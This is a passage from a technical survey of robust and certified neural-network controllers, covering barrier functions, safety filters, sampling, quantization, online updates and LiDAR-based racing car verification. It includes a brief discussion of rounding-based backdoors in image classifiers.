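for some a between 0 and 1. Suppose a cart follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the wall is at 1 m, h is the distance 1 − x, and a is 0.2. At x = 0.5 the next distance has to be at least 0.4, so the largest permitted command is 0.1. The distance shrinks by at most 20 percent per step and never reaches zero.

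A barrier function for a cart with momentum has to include the cart's speed as well as its distance from the wall. If the cart moves at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², it needs 2 m to stop. When h is only the distance, it is still positive at 1.5 m from the wall, but every command ends in a collision.

A safety condition has to allow for disturbances. Suppose h is a cart's distance from a wall, and the condition requires h at the next step to be at least 0.8h. If something pushes the cart 0.1 m toward the wall at every step, the condition guarantees only that the next h is at least 0.8h − 0.1. In the worst case h falls toward −0.5, half a metre beyond the wall. Under input-to-state safety, the control loop may leave the safe set, but it stays in a larger set whose size depends on the disturbance bound. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021)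 requires the larger set to shrink to the original one when the disturbance is zero. For the cart, a designer can set the software's boundary at 0.5 m to protect a real wall at 1 m.

An unsuitable controller may allow unlimited expansion. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, give the example

rate of change of x = −x + x²(u + d)

with the safe set x ≤ 2. Without a disturbance d, the command u = 0 is safe, and the state even returns if it starts outside. With d = 1, the state at 2 rises at a rate of 2 and grows without bound. They add the command u = −x², and prove that x then stays below 2 + d²/4, or 2.25 for d = 1. This bound is cautious, because at x = 2 the new controller reduces x at a rate of 14 despite the disturbance. But it sends a command of −4 there, so the actuator has to be strong enough.

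Kolathaya and Ames motivate the method with failures in earlier work. Small sensing errors made a lane-keeping system cross the boundaries of narrow lanes, and delays in sensing and actuation caused collisions between flying vehicles. Later papers, including *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) and *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025), use the same definition for other robots. In all these definitions, the disturbance is added to the command. They therefore cover a delay or motor lag only if the difference between the requested and the applied command has a known bound.

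### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the plant and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe one. If the network outputs a command of 0.3 when the cart is at 0.5 m, the filter with a = 0.2 sends 0.1 instead.

Schoellig and colleagues compare several ways to decide which commands are safe. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backward from the forbidden states to find nearly the largest possible safe set, but it uses a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A barrier function takes little computation to evaluate during operation, but a valid one is hard to find for a nonlinear plant and usually covers a smaller safe set.

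A predictive safety filter needs only a small invariant set, such as a region around a resting point where a simple controller can keep the system. At every step, the filter searches for a backup plan that starts with the network's command and reaches this set without breaking a limit. If it finds one, it sends the command unchanged. If the model is exact, a backup plan also exists at the next step, because the filter can continue the previous plan and then use the simple controller. A disturbance can make the previous plan unusable, so the robust version tightens the limits along the plan, as for a tube.

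### A network in place of a predictive controller

Robust model predictive control (MPC) computes a new plan with tightened limits at every step, and this can take too long on a small computer. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) train a network to imitate the MPC and extend the MPC's safety guarantee to the network. They choose the largest permitted difference ε between the network's commands and the MPC's, design the MPC to withstand disturbances of up to ε in its own commands, and train the network so that its error stays below ε.

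Lipschitz bounds limit the error between training samples, as they do for a network that models the plant. If the error is at most ε_D at the samples, and the MPC and the network have Lipschitz bounds L_MPC and L_NN, the proof requires a sample within (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN) of every state to keep the error within ε everywhere. In a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations as states, ε was 0.05, ε_D was 0.01, and the Lipschitz bounds were 3.15 and 3.5, so every state had to have a sample within 0.006. This took 6.4 million samples. In 100 test runs, the largest command error was 0.0009, and neither controller broke a limit. The network cut the average computing time from 20.7 to 0.6 milliseconds.

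The guarantee becomes probabilistic because an MPC law can have kinks or jumps where different limits become active. The error bound requires the state and its nearby sample to lie in the same region, where the law has a Lipschitz bound. Alsmeier and colleagues assume that the irregular states between regions have zero total volume, and that bounded random noise with a continuous distribution acts at every step. Without such noise, the state could land exactly on an irregular state, but with it the probability of doing so is zero, so the limits hold with probability one ("almost surely").

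The theorem also requires every regular state to have a close enough sample in its own region, and Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense sampling alone does not ensure this. The condition rules out large jumps in the MPC command. If the command jumps by 0.2, a continuous network must be wrong by about 0.1 or more on at least one side, so its error exceeds 0.05 throughout a narrow strip next to the jump. The state can enter that strip with positive probability.

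Some inputs to the reactor's certificate are also estimates. Alsmeier and colleagues calculated L_MPC from finite differences at 10,000 points, which could miss a steeper slope elsewhere, and approximated the invariant set on a grid. The simulations support these estimates but do not prove that they are bounds.

### Do these methods make the built-in guarantee redundant?

When a filter checks every command, its safety proof does not use the network's guarantee, so how the network was built may seem unimportant. Schoellig and colleagues describe safety filters as independent of the policy, and the cart's filter would protect the wall just as well from a network with a Lipschitz bound of 1,000.

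However, the filter usually relies on the same plant model and disturbance bound as the stability proof. If the real disturbance is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the filtered cart can go 1.0 m past its software boundary instead of 0.5 m, and the tube around a contracting loop also doubles in width. The two safeguards can therefore fail together, so an engineer should not count them as independent.

A built-in guarantee can also make the tube smaller. The earlier controller for the unstable plant, u = −1.2x − 0.9ψ(x), makes the loop contract at a rate of 0.9 for every setting of the network ψ, as long as the actuator does not saturate. With a disturbance of 0.1, the tube has a radius of 1.0. Reducing the coefficient of ψ from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the radius to 0.2.

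The second example in Alsmeier and colleagues' paper, a drone that moves vertically, lacks contraction. The MPC's predictions allow gaps to grow by 5 percent per step. After 29 steps the uncertainty reaches 9.41, which cuts the usable altitude range from 60 to 41 metres and the speed range from 50 to 31 m/s. If feedback made the gaps shrink by 10 percent per step with no overshoot, the same disturbance would cause a gap of at most 1.5 over any horizon. Alsmeier and colleagues note that feedback alone does not guarantee such contraction.

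A tighter Lipschitz bound also reduces the amount of training data needed. In the reactor example, if the network's bound L_NN were 35 instead of 3.5, the samples would have to be 5.7 times closer together. With four states, that would require about 1,100 times as many samples, or 7 billion. Alsmeier and colleagues enforced the bound by adjusting the network's weights during training, but a network of sandwich layers would satisfy it by construction.

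Adding a filter means stability must be checked again, because the plant now receives the filter's command instead of the network's. The cart's filter sends the smaller of the network's command and 0.2 · (1 − x), so its output has a Lipschitz bound equal to the larger of the network's bound and 0.2. A predictive filter's command can jump between neighbouring states, as an MPC command can, and the network's bound then no longer limits how sharply the command changes. The original stability proof still applies if the filter never intervenes inside the tube, which is easier to achieve when the tube is narrow.

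## Sampling, arithmetic and later updates

A stability proof applies to the controller's equations, but the program on the machine reads the sensors only at intervals and rounds the numbers it computes, and engineers may replace its weights after the proof. Any of these differences can mean the proof doesn't apply to the program.

### Holding a command between readings

Take the integrator from the delay example, whose output changes at a rate equal to the command, with a controller of gain 30 per second. In continuous time this loop is stable, as it would be for any positive gain. But a computer reads the output x only once every h seconds and holds the command −30x until the next reading. In that time the output moves by −30h · x, so

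next x = (1 − 30h) · x

With h = 0.05 seconds the factor is −0.5, and the loop settles. With h = 0.08 the factor is −1.4, so each reading is on the opposite side of the target from the last and 40 percent farther away. The controller's Lipschitz bound is 30 in both cases. The loop becomes unstable at h = 2/30, or about 0.067 seconds, and at half that value if the computer needs a full period to calculate each command.

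A built-in Lipschitz bound L helps an engineer choose the sampling period h. If a memoryless network with positive slopes of at most L replaces the gain, the loop is stable whenever h · L is below 2.

A network with memory updates its state once per step. If it contracts with α = 0.99, a difference between two of its states takes 69 steps to halve, which is 0.7 seconds at 100 steps per second and 1.4 seconds at 50. The same weights therefore give a slower controller when the computer runs at half speed.

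### Irregular sampling

Computers don't always keep to a fixed period, and it isn't enough to check that the loop is stable at each period that may occur. Consider a 1 kg cart without friction, whose controller applies a force of

−100 × position − 10 × velocity

in newtons. With a constant period, the loop is stable for any value below 0.2 seconds. At 0.18 seconds deviations eventually shrink by about 9 percent per step, and at 0.05 seconds by about 21 percent. But if the period alternates between 0.18 and 0.05 seconds, they grow by 32 percent with every pair of steps.

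*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) certifies neural controllers that deliberately sample at irregular intervals to save communication. In one version, a trigger checks the state at regular intervals and sends it to the network only when the state has changed enough. In the other, the controller calculates in advance when it will need the next reading. Solving semidefinite programs gives the trigger's settings and an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop settles. The example is a simulated inverted pendulum.

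The certificate assumes a discrete-time plant with known matrices, plus an uncertain part that satisfies an integral quadratic constraint (IQC). It also assumes that sensors measure the whole state. Most importantly, the trigger determines when to sample, so the certificate no longer applies if an overloaded processor misses a triggered update.

### When the discretized model is wrong

Designers of digital controllers usually work with a model that predicts the state one period ahead. For a nonlinear plant the exact version is rarely available, so they approximate it. Nešić and Loría, in *On uniform asymptotic stability of time-varying parameterized discrete-time cascades*, give an example in which the approximation is stable and the plant is not, even though the plant is linear. It is again a frictionless 1 kg cart, with a sampling period of T seconds and the controller

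command = −(position + 2 × velocity) / T

The designer uses Euler's method, which assumes that the velocity stays constant during each period. In this model, deviations die out if the period is shorter than half a second.

If the real cart starts at its target with a velocity of 1 m/s, the command is −2/T, which changes the velocity to −1 m/s over one period. During that period the cart moves T/4 metres away and returns exactly to the target. It does the same on the other side in the next period and keeps alternating forever, however small T is. In the Euler model, the velocity instead drops to 1 − T after two steps.

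Euler's method leaves out half the command times T², the distance that the cart gains or loses by accelerating during a step. This distance is normally negligible when the period T is short, but here the controller's gain grows as T shrinks. Nešić and Loría state conditions under which stability carries over from the approximate model to the exact one. One condition is that the one-step difference between the two models, divided by T, goes to zero as T does. A controller whose Lipschitz bound stays fixed as T shrinks meets this condition on the cart. If its command is at most 10 newtons and T is 0.01 seconds, the omitted distance is at most 0.5 millimetres per step, and halving the period cuts that limit to a quarter.

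Nešić and Loría's theorem covers all sampling periods below some limit, but they warn that the hardware may not be able to sample fast enough. The theorem also guarantees only practical stability, meaning that the state reaches a small region around the target but not necessarily the target itself. *Semiglobal exponential input-to-state stability of sampled-data systems* (Vallarella, Cardone and Haimovich, 2020) studies the same problem with irregular sampling and disturbances.

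The oscillating cart also shows that a discrete-time safety proof can miss movement between readings. The cart's position is zero at every reading, even though it keeps moving. A proof about sampled states must therefore allow for this movement. If a machine moves at no more than 5 m/s and takes a reading every 0.02 seconds, it is never more than 0.05 m from its position at the nearest reading.

### Rounded weights

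A built-in guarantee holds for every value of the trainable numbers, but the machine often stores weights computed from those numbers. In the earlier network next x = a · x + u, with a = θ / (1 + |θ|), rounding θ preserves the guarantee, but rounding a can break it. If the machine stores a to the nearest 1/128, every value above about 0.996 becomes 1, and the network never forgets an input. In the 32-bit floating-point format that most networks use, this happens only if a is within about 0.00000003 of 1.

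Engineers can recompute many built-in bounds from the stored weights. For a feedforward network with common activation functions, the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each weight matrix can stretch a vector) is a valid Lipschitz bound, although it may be looser than the one the construction guaranteed. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a fast method that tracks its own rounding error and never underestimates the norms. For one image classifier, it took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours in exact arithmetic.

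Revay and colleagues derive conditions under which a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) is contracting and satisfies a gain bound. Once the weights are fixed, these conditions become linear matrix inequalities, so a standard solver can test them again. Their construction adds only a small constant ε as a margin, and coarse rounding can eliminate it.

### Solving the implicit layer

In a REN whose neurons feed one another in loops, the computer has to solve an equation at every step. A single neuron shows what rounding does to it:

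z = ReLU(0.8z + u)

For u = 1, the solution is z = 5. Rounding the weight to the nearest quarter gives 0.75 and moves the solution to 4. Rounding it to the nearest half gives 1, and the equation becomes z = z + 1, which has no solution.

Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, prove the general rule for a class of networks closely related to the REN's implicit layer. Each network has a margin m, which is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in the example. If the change in the weight matrix has a spectral norm below m, the equation still has exactly one solution and the solver still converges. The solution moves by at most that norm divided by m, times the size of the new solution. In the example this bound is 0.05/0.2 × 4 = 1, which equals the actual shift.

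They tested the rule on a classifier of handwritten digits with a margin of 0.227. The solver diverged with three- or four-bit weights and converged with five or more bits. When the network was trained to account for rounding, four bits were enough. With eight bits, the theorem limits the relative shift of the solution to 18 percent, and the measured shift was much smaller. These experiments did not include a control loop. A REN's contraction also depends on weights outside the implicit layer, so contraction must be checked separately with the test above.

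The solver also stops before it reaches the exact solution. Suppose it repeatedly replaces z with ReLU(0.8z + 1), which reduces the error by 20 percent each time, and stops when z changes by less than 0.01. The remaining error can be up to 0.04, because the later changes would have added up to as much as four times the last one. If the solver starts from the previous time step's answer to save time, this error depends on the past, so the controller has a little memory that its equations don't include. RENs without loops between neurons need no solver, and Revay and colleagues report that they often perform about as well as those with loops.

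### Arithmetic while the controller runs

Checking the stored weights proves a bound for exact arithmetic with those weights. The processor also rounds during the calculation, and a rounded function has no Lipschitz bound. For example, rounding to the nearest 0.01 turns 0.00499 into 0 and 0.00501 into 0.01, so the outputs differ by 500 times as much as the inputs. Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz bound of the exact network and adds a separate bound on the rounding. If rounding never moves the output by more than ε, then

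difference in outputs ≤ L × difference in inputs + 2ε

Overflow is more dangerous than rounding. Some processors use fixed-point numbers that wrap around, so in 8-bit arithmetic 127 + 1 gives −128. This could turn the strongest push in one direction into the strongest push in the other. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) keeps the network's internal state in a region where wrapping is unlikely. Arithmetic that clips at 127 keeps the sign from flipping.

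Researchers have also exploited rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, but in 64-bit arithmetic it equals 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a neuron that computes such a sum in an image classifier and used it to trigger wrong answers. The classifier was right 98.11 percent of the time in one format and 0.11 percent in the other. Other versions were triggered by the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. Every verification program they tested missed the format trigger and the hardest of the order triggers.

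Murray's attack works on Lipschitz bounds specifically. He added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz bound stays the same because it doesn't depend on added constants. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, but 24 of the 9,549 images certified as robust had a nearby image that the network classified differently.

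A network with a built-in Lipschitz bound is vulnerable to the same trick, since the constants are free parameters. But both attacks require deliberately designed weights. In the normally trained networks, Murray found violations only between inputs less than about 0.000002 apart, and none between ordinary test images at the usual distances. Szász and colleagues add that verification can be sound if the order and precision of the calculation are fixed and the verifier follows them exactly. A controller on a simple single-threaded processor can meet this requirement more easily than a large network on a graphics processor.

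### Rounding beside the other errors

For a normally trained controller in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding is probably negligible. The cart from the tube example, with α = 0.9, gives an estimate, since an error of the same size in every command can move it by up to ten times that error. The estimate assumes that commands go up to 1, the numbers inside the network are of similar size, and rounding errors from 300 successive operations add up in the worst way.

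| Source of error | Largest error in the command | Largest effect on position |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit rounding, 300 operations | 0.00002 | 0.2 mm |
| command rounded to 8 bits | 0.004 | 4 cm |
| motor 5 percent weaker than modeled | 0.05 | 50 cm |
| disturbance assumed in the example | 0.1 | 1 m |

A small error in the motor model has over a thousand times as much effect as 32-bit rounding. This estimate fails if the network subtracts huge numbers from each other, as in Murray's attack, or if the loop has almost no stability margin.

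Networks rounded to 8 bits need an explicit bound on the rounding error. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) defines this bound as an upper limit on the difference between the outputs of the original and rounded networks over a given set of inputs. An engineer can add this limit to the disturbance in a tube calculation. In *Quantized Deep Path-following Control on a Microcontroller* (2023), an 8-bit network followed a path slightly less accurately than the optimizer it imitated, even with a simple extra controller to compensate for the rounding. The paper leaves performance guarantees to future work.

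### Replacing a controller while it runs

Switching repeatedly between two controllers can destabilize a plant that each of them stabilizes alone. Suppose a plant has two states, and at each step they take whatever values the controller commands. Controller A sets the first state to twice the second and the second to zero. Controller B sets the second to twice the first and the first to zero. Either controller alone brings both states to zero within two steps. But if the states start at (0, 1) and the controllers alternate, beginning with A, the states go to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and so on, with the nonzero value doubling at each step.

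Giving every new version the same built-in bound doesn't prevent this, since both controllers here have a Lipschitz constant of 2. Engineers can avoid the problem by stopping the machine for each update and restarting it from a state that the new certificate covers.

Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, give a condition for updates during operation. They use a Youla-type controller in which a trainable system Q acts on the disturbances that a plant model reconstructs. The new Q may take over in state x if

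γ_P · (γ_Q + 1) · |x| ≤ r

where γ_P is the gain of the plant, including any base controller, γ_Q is the gain of the new Q, and r is a budget that the designer sets for this update. All the Qs must also stay below a common gain limit.

The proof treats each update as a fresh start, in which the new Q has zero memory and receives the present state as its first input, as if a disturbance had just pushed the plant there. The size of the response to this push is at most γ_P · (γ_Q + 1) · |x|, which the condition keeps within r. If the squares of all the budgets have a finite sum, then disturbances of finite size, measured as before, cause a response of finite size, however many updates there are.

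For the stable plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), γ_P is 2. Suppose the budget starts at 6 and halves with each update.

| Update | Budget r | State at the update | Largest gain allowed for the new Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| second | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| third, attempted at once | 1.5 | 1 | none |
| third, attempted later | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2 |

If the condition allows no gain, the old controller stays in place. The designer can attempt updates on a fixed schedule and calculate the permitted gain each time, or fix the gain and wait until the state is small enough. The optimization that produces the new Q can stop early, because stability depends only on the gain of Q.

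Saccani and colleagues used RENs with prescribed gains to steer two simulated robots through a narrow passage, attempting to update the controller every 0.1 seconds. Over 50 runs, the average loss was 35.1 percent lower than with a fixed controller, and 40.3 percent lower when the robots were subjected to sudden pushes. The loss penalized collisions, but the theorem guarantees only stability, not collision avoidance.

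It also requires a disturbance of finite total size, so it does not cover a steady wind. Another version allows disturbances that are only bounded, and its budgets need not shrink. Unless the budgets meet further conditions, however, it guarantees only that the states stay bounded. Both versions need an upper bound on the plant's gain and a measurement of the whole state.

The controller's plant model must also be exact, and Saccani and colleagues leave robustness to model error for future work. The table shows the effect of such an error. If the real plant responds 60 percent more strongly to commands than the model, the reconstructed disturbance includes 0.6 times the last command, so the small-gain condition requires γ_Q to be below 1/0.6, or about 1.67. With the model's γ_P of 2, the update rule permits a gain of 2, and a Q that doubles its input makes deviations in the real loop grow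 by 20 percent per step. A common gain limit below 1.67 would keep the real loop stable with any single Q, but the proof for repeated updates would still not cover this case.

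## Sensor faults and tests on hardware

The proofs so far assume that the sensors measure the state exactly or that their errors stay below a known limit. When the errors are small, a built-in Lipschitz bound limits their effect on the command. But sensors can give completely false readings. In tests on a small racing car, such readings caused crashes even with networks that had passed a formal safety check.

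### Small sensor errors

With a Lipschitz bound L, a sensor error of size ε changes the command by at most L · ε, which acts like a disturbance on a stable loop. Take the earlier stable plant with a network φ whose Lipschitz bound is 0.4, and let n be the sensor error:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + φ(x(t) + n(t))

The loop contracts at a rate of 0.9 and the sensor error adds at most 0.4ε per step, so by the tube formula this run stays within 0.4ε/(1 − 0.9) = 4ε of a run with perfect readings. For example, readings that are off by up to 0.02 move the state by at most 0.08. *Stable and robust neural network controllers* (2021) proves a related result for a controller that uses a network to estimate unknown dynamics. It shows that with bounded measurement noise, the tracking error converges to a range whose size depends on the network's Lipschitz constant.

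A network that chooses among a few fixed actions can make the same choice despite small errors in its inputs. In *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) use a network that scores every action and takes the one with the highest score. Its construction ensures that no score changes by more than the largest error in any single input. If the best action scores 3.0 and the next 2.6, the choice cannot change while every input error is below 0.2, because the first score stays above 2.8 and the second stays below it. The construction does not guarantee such gaps between scores, so training has to produce them. Nie and colleagues tested the method on classic control tasks and video games.

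In 2024, Barbara and colleagues simulated a pendulum and the game Pong to measure how much error a policy could tolerate. On the pendulum, limiting L to 4 barely lowered the reward under clean conditions, to −157 from −153 for an unconstrained policy. Only the bounded policy could still hold the pendulum upright when the readings arrived 0.1 seconds late, or when they contained small errors calculated to do the most harm. A bound of 3 was too strict, because the best way to swing up a pendulum involves abrupt changes of torque.

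In Pong, the policy's input is an image and the best possible score is 21. In the last column, the size of an image error is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Policy | Lipschitz bound | Average score without errors | Smallest calculated error that makes it lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | none | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| sandwich layers | 100 | 20.2 | 43 |
| sandwich layers | 10 | 19.5 | over 200 |
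| spectral normalization | 100 | 14.8 | 21 |
| spectral normalization | 10 | −19.4 | loses without errors |

Barbara and colleagues left open whether real robots would benefit in the same way.

### The F1/10 racing car

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale autonomous racing car. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained networks to steer it through a corridor with right-angle turns, verified them on a model and then used them to drive the real car. The car's only sensor was a LiDAR, which sends out laser rays and measures the distance to whatever each ray hits.

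The car model has four states: two position coordinates, the speed and the heading. With the constant throttle used in the study, the speed follows

rate of change of speed = 1.633 × (2.4 − speed)

so it settles at 2.4 m/s. The network controls only the steering angle, between −15 and 15 degrees. At full steering, the modeled car drives a circle with a radius of about 1.7 metres, in a corridor 1.5 metres wide. The model neglects sideways slip, which is small at this speed.

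The LiDAR model calculates each reading from the positions of the walls. If a wall is 0.75 metres away, a ray at 60 degrees to its perpendicular travels 0.75/cos(60°) = 1.5 metres. Readings stop at 5 metres, the longest distance the unit measured reliably. When a ray grazes a wall, its reading is very sensitive to the car's heading. For the same wall, a ray at 80 degrees measures 4.3 metres and one at 81 degrees measures 4.8.

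A full scan has 1,081 rays, but most of the networks received only 21 because the effort of verification grows exponentially with the number of rays. Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve of these 21-ray networks, each with two hidden layers of either 64 or 128 neurons. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to increase a reward. The reward favoured driving without a crash and penalized strong steering outside the turns. They trained half of the networks with the DDPG algorithm and half with TD3, a later variant designed for more stable training.

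The safety property was that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the corridor would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take the first turn. The verification program, Verisig, calculates a region that contains every state the modeled car could reach. Ivanov and colleagues kept this region small by dividing the starting range into strips of half a centimetre or less. Verisig proved the property for seven of the twelve networks and ran out of time or crashed on the other five. It came close to a proof for one network with 41 rays, but could not handle 61. For the seven networks it verified, a strip took 1 to 2.5 hours on average, and the network accounted for only about a tenth of that time.

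They then drove the car with each of the twelve networks ten times in each of two conditions, for 7 seconds per run. The corridor had the same dimensions as the modeled one. In the first condition they covered most reflective surfaces, and in the second they left the corridor as it was. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the 0.3 metres in the proof.

| Networks | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified corridor |
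|---|---|---|
| all twelve | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |
| seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| six trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| six trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

With the surfaces covered, about 90 percent of the runs were safe, which suggests that the models of the car and the LiDAR were fairly accurate under these conditions. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour there, but the networks without a proof did just as well as those with one, so the proof did not help to predict which networks would crash. In the unmodified corridor, the training algorithm mattered much more than the proof, and one verified network crashed in all ten runs.

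The crashes came from false LiDAR readings. When a ray hits a reflective surface, it can bounce away instead of returning, and the LiDAR then detects nothing there. A few such faults remained even with the surfaces covered, and these also caused crashes. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulation by removing five random rays near the turn. The verified network that had crashed in every real run was safe in 24 percent of simulated runs, while two TD3 networks were safe in 75 and 83 percent. Neither training algorithm produced a network that could handle these faults.

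### Why a Lipschitz bound would not have prevented the crashes

Ivanov and colleagues verified ordinary networks, without built-in bounds, after training. The proof failed on the real car because of the LiDAR model. A stability proof for a network with a built-in guarantee also depends on such a model, because the sensors are part of the plant, so a missing LiDAR ray is a model error there too.

Suppose the network had a Lipschitz bound of 5 degrees of steering per metre. If all 21 readings are off by 0.02 metres, the total error is √21 × 0.02 = 0.09 metres, and the steering changes by less than half a degree. If five of the readings are 5 metres instead of 1.5, the total error is √5 × 3.5 = 7.8 metres. The bound then allows a change of 39 degrees, which is more than the whole steering range.

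A much smaller L would limit the damage, but it would also prevent the car from turning. To keep the change in steering below 3 degrees, L would have to be less than 0.4 degrees per metre. But when the car approaches the end of the corridor, a real wall may shorten five rays from 5 metres to 1.5, and the network has to steer hard. The false opening changes the input by the same amount as the real wall, so no Lipschitz bound can suppress the response to the opening and still allow a hard turn at the wall.

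Rejecting sudden jumps in the readings isn't reliable either, because correct readings can also jump. As the car passes the inside corner of a turn, a ray that was hitting the near wall can suddenly reach the far one.

### Verifying against a learned model of the reflections

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, used recordings from the same tests to add reflections to the LiDAR model. They kept the geometric model and trained a second network, the noise model, to predict from the car's position and heading which rays would disappear. The combined model sets those readings to 5 metres. They chose a yes-or-no prediction for each ray because a network that generates distances directly is continuous, so it would also produce distances between 1.5 and 5 metres, which never occur in the real fault and make verification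 harder.

The recordings contained no true positions, so Waite and colleagues estimated them from the LiDAR data. They then simulated the twelve controllers with noise models of different sizes. The medium model in the table has five layers of 100 neurons and predicted every ray correctly in 87 percent of scans. The large one has six layers of 200 neurons and reached 100 percent after rounding.

| Controller | Safe real runs | Safe simulated runs, medium model | Safe simulated runs, large model |
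|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, first | 0% | 16% | 8% |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, second | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, third | 80% | 88% | 97% |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, first | 80% | 69% | 63% |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, second | 40% | 88% | 88% |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, third | 0% | 29% | 27% |
| TD3, all six | 90% each | 64 to 98% | 74 to 100% |

The noise model identifies most of the dangerous controllers, which the original LiDAR model could not do. But it greatly overestimates the safety of the fifth controller. If that controller's true rate of safe runs were 88 percent, the chance of four or fewer safe runs in ten would be about 1 in 2,500. The accuracy figures also come from the training data, because Waite and colleagues had only 115 recorded runs and used all of them for training.

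For the final proof, they added a small network meant to restore the missing rays before the scan reaches the controller. They then verified one TD3 controller with the medium noise model. Verisig often had to follow several possibilities because a ray might or might not disappear, and they had to cut the 20-centimetre starting range into more than 8,000 strips. Each strip took about three hours on average, for a total of 2.8 years of computing, although many ran in parallel.

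The result is a proof that the modeled car takes the turn safely despite the modeled reflections. The proof holds only if the car starts exactly parallel to the walls and exactly 9 metres from the wall ahead. It also depends on a noise model that got at least one ray wrong in 13 percent of the scans it was trained on. Waite and colleagues did not drive the car with the added network, and they list an experiment on a real platform as future work. They describe all twelve original controllers as verified, but the 2019 study contains complete proofs for only seven.

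### Bounded and contracting policies on robots

Recent experiments have put Lipschitz-bounded policies on walking robots, mostly to stop them from shaking. Simulators often let motors change their torque instantly, so a policy trained in simulation may send rapidly changing commands that a real motor can't follow. In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested a policy bounded by spectral normalization on TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100 kg humanoid robot. The policy sends torque commands to twelve leg joints 250 times per second. An unconstrained policy caused vibrations. Spectral normalization produced stability similar to that of an earlier method, which penalizes high sensitivity during training, and used less memory. It worked on this robot even though it had performed badly in Pong when the bound was tight.

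Shin and colleagues also estimated the policy's sensitivity during training and found that it stayed within the intended limit. This supports the claim about the network, but without a theorem about the loop of policy and robot, the experiment does not prove that the robot will stay upright. The program uses a fast method to estimate how much each layer can stretch its input. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so the actual Lipschitz bound can be slightly higher than intended.

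*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) uses the bound on a policy's sensitivity to limit the robot's stiffness. If a policy responds to a displacement of 1 centimetre with a force of at most 5 newtons, it contributes a stiffness of at most 500 newtons per metre. The method derives a separate sensitivity limit for each direction from the stiffness the task allows. It enforces these limits with a penalty during training, so they are not built-in guarantees.

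Contraction has also been tested on hardware. In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with a reward for its task and a penalty whenever the contraction condition failed. They compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with two other learned controllers, RMA and TumblerNet. In a handstand test, the robot stayed within a marked circle when trained with the contraction penalty, but left the circle and eventually the platform with each of the other three controllers. Zinage and colleagues also report that their controller withstood strong disturbances, such as wind, that were absent from training.

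The test is good evidence that the penalty improved the controller, but the certificate applies to the simulated loop. The certificate uses the position and velocity of the robot's centre of mass, which the simulator provides during training but the controller does not receive on the real robot. Zinage and colleagues derive bounds that are meant to extend the certificate to the real machine. Their analysis assumes smooth equations of motion, but the robot's motion changes abruptly when a foot strikes the ground. The test showed that the robot stayed inside a circle, which doesn't confirm the smoothness assumption.

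Other work also relies on assumptions that a successful run cannot confirm. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025), which includes experiments on a real robot, proves that an optimal policy makes trajectories converge if at least one contracting policy exists. But training usually finds only an approximately optimal policy. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) trains directly on the real actuator, where trial commands could destabilize the loop, so a safety filter based on a contraction condition corrects such commands as little as possible.

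### A learned correction on a powertrain

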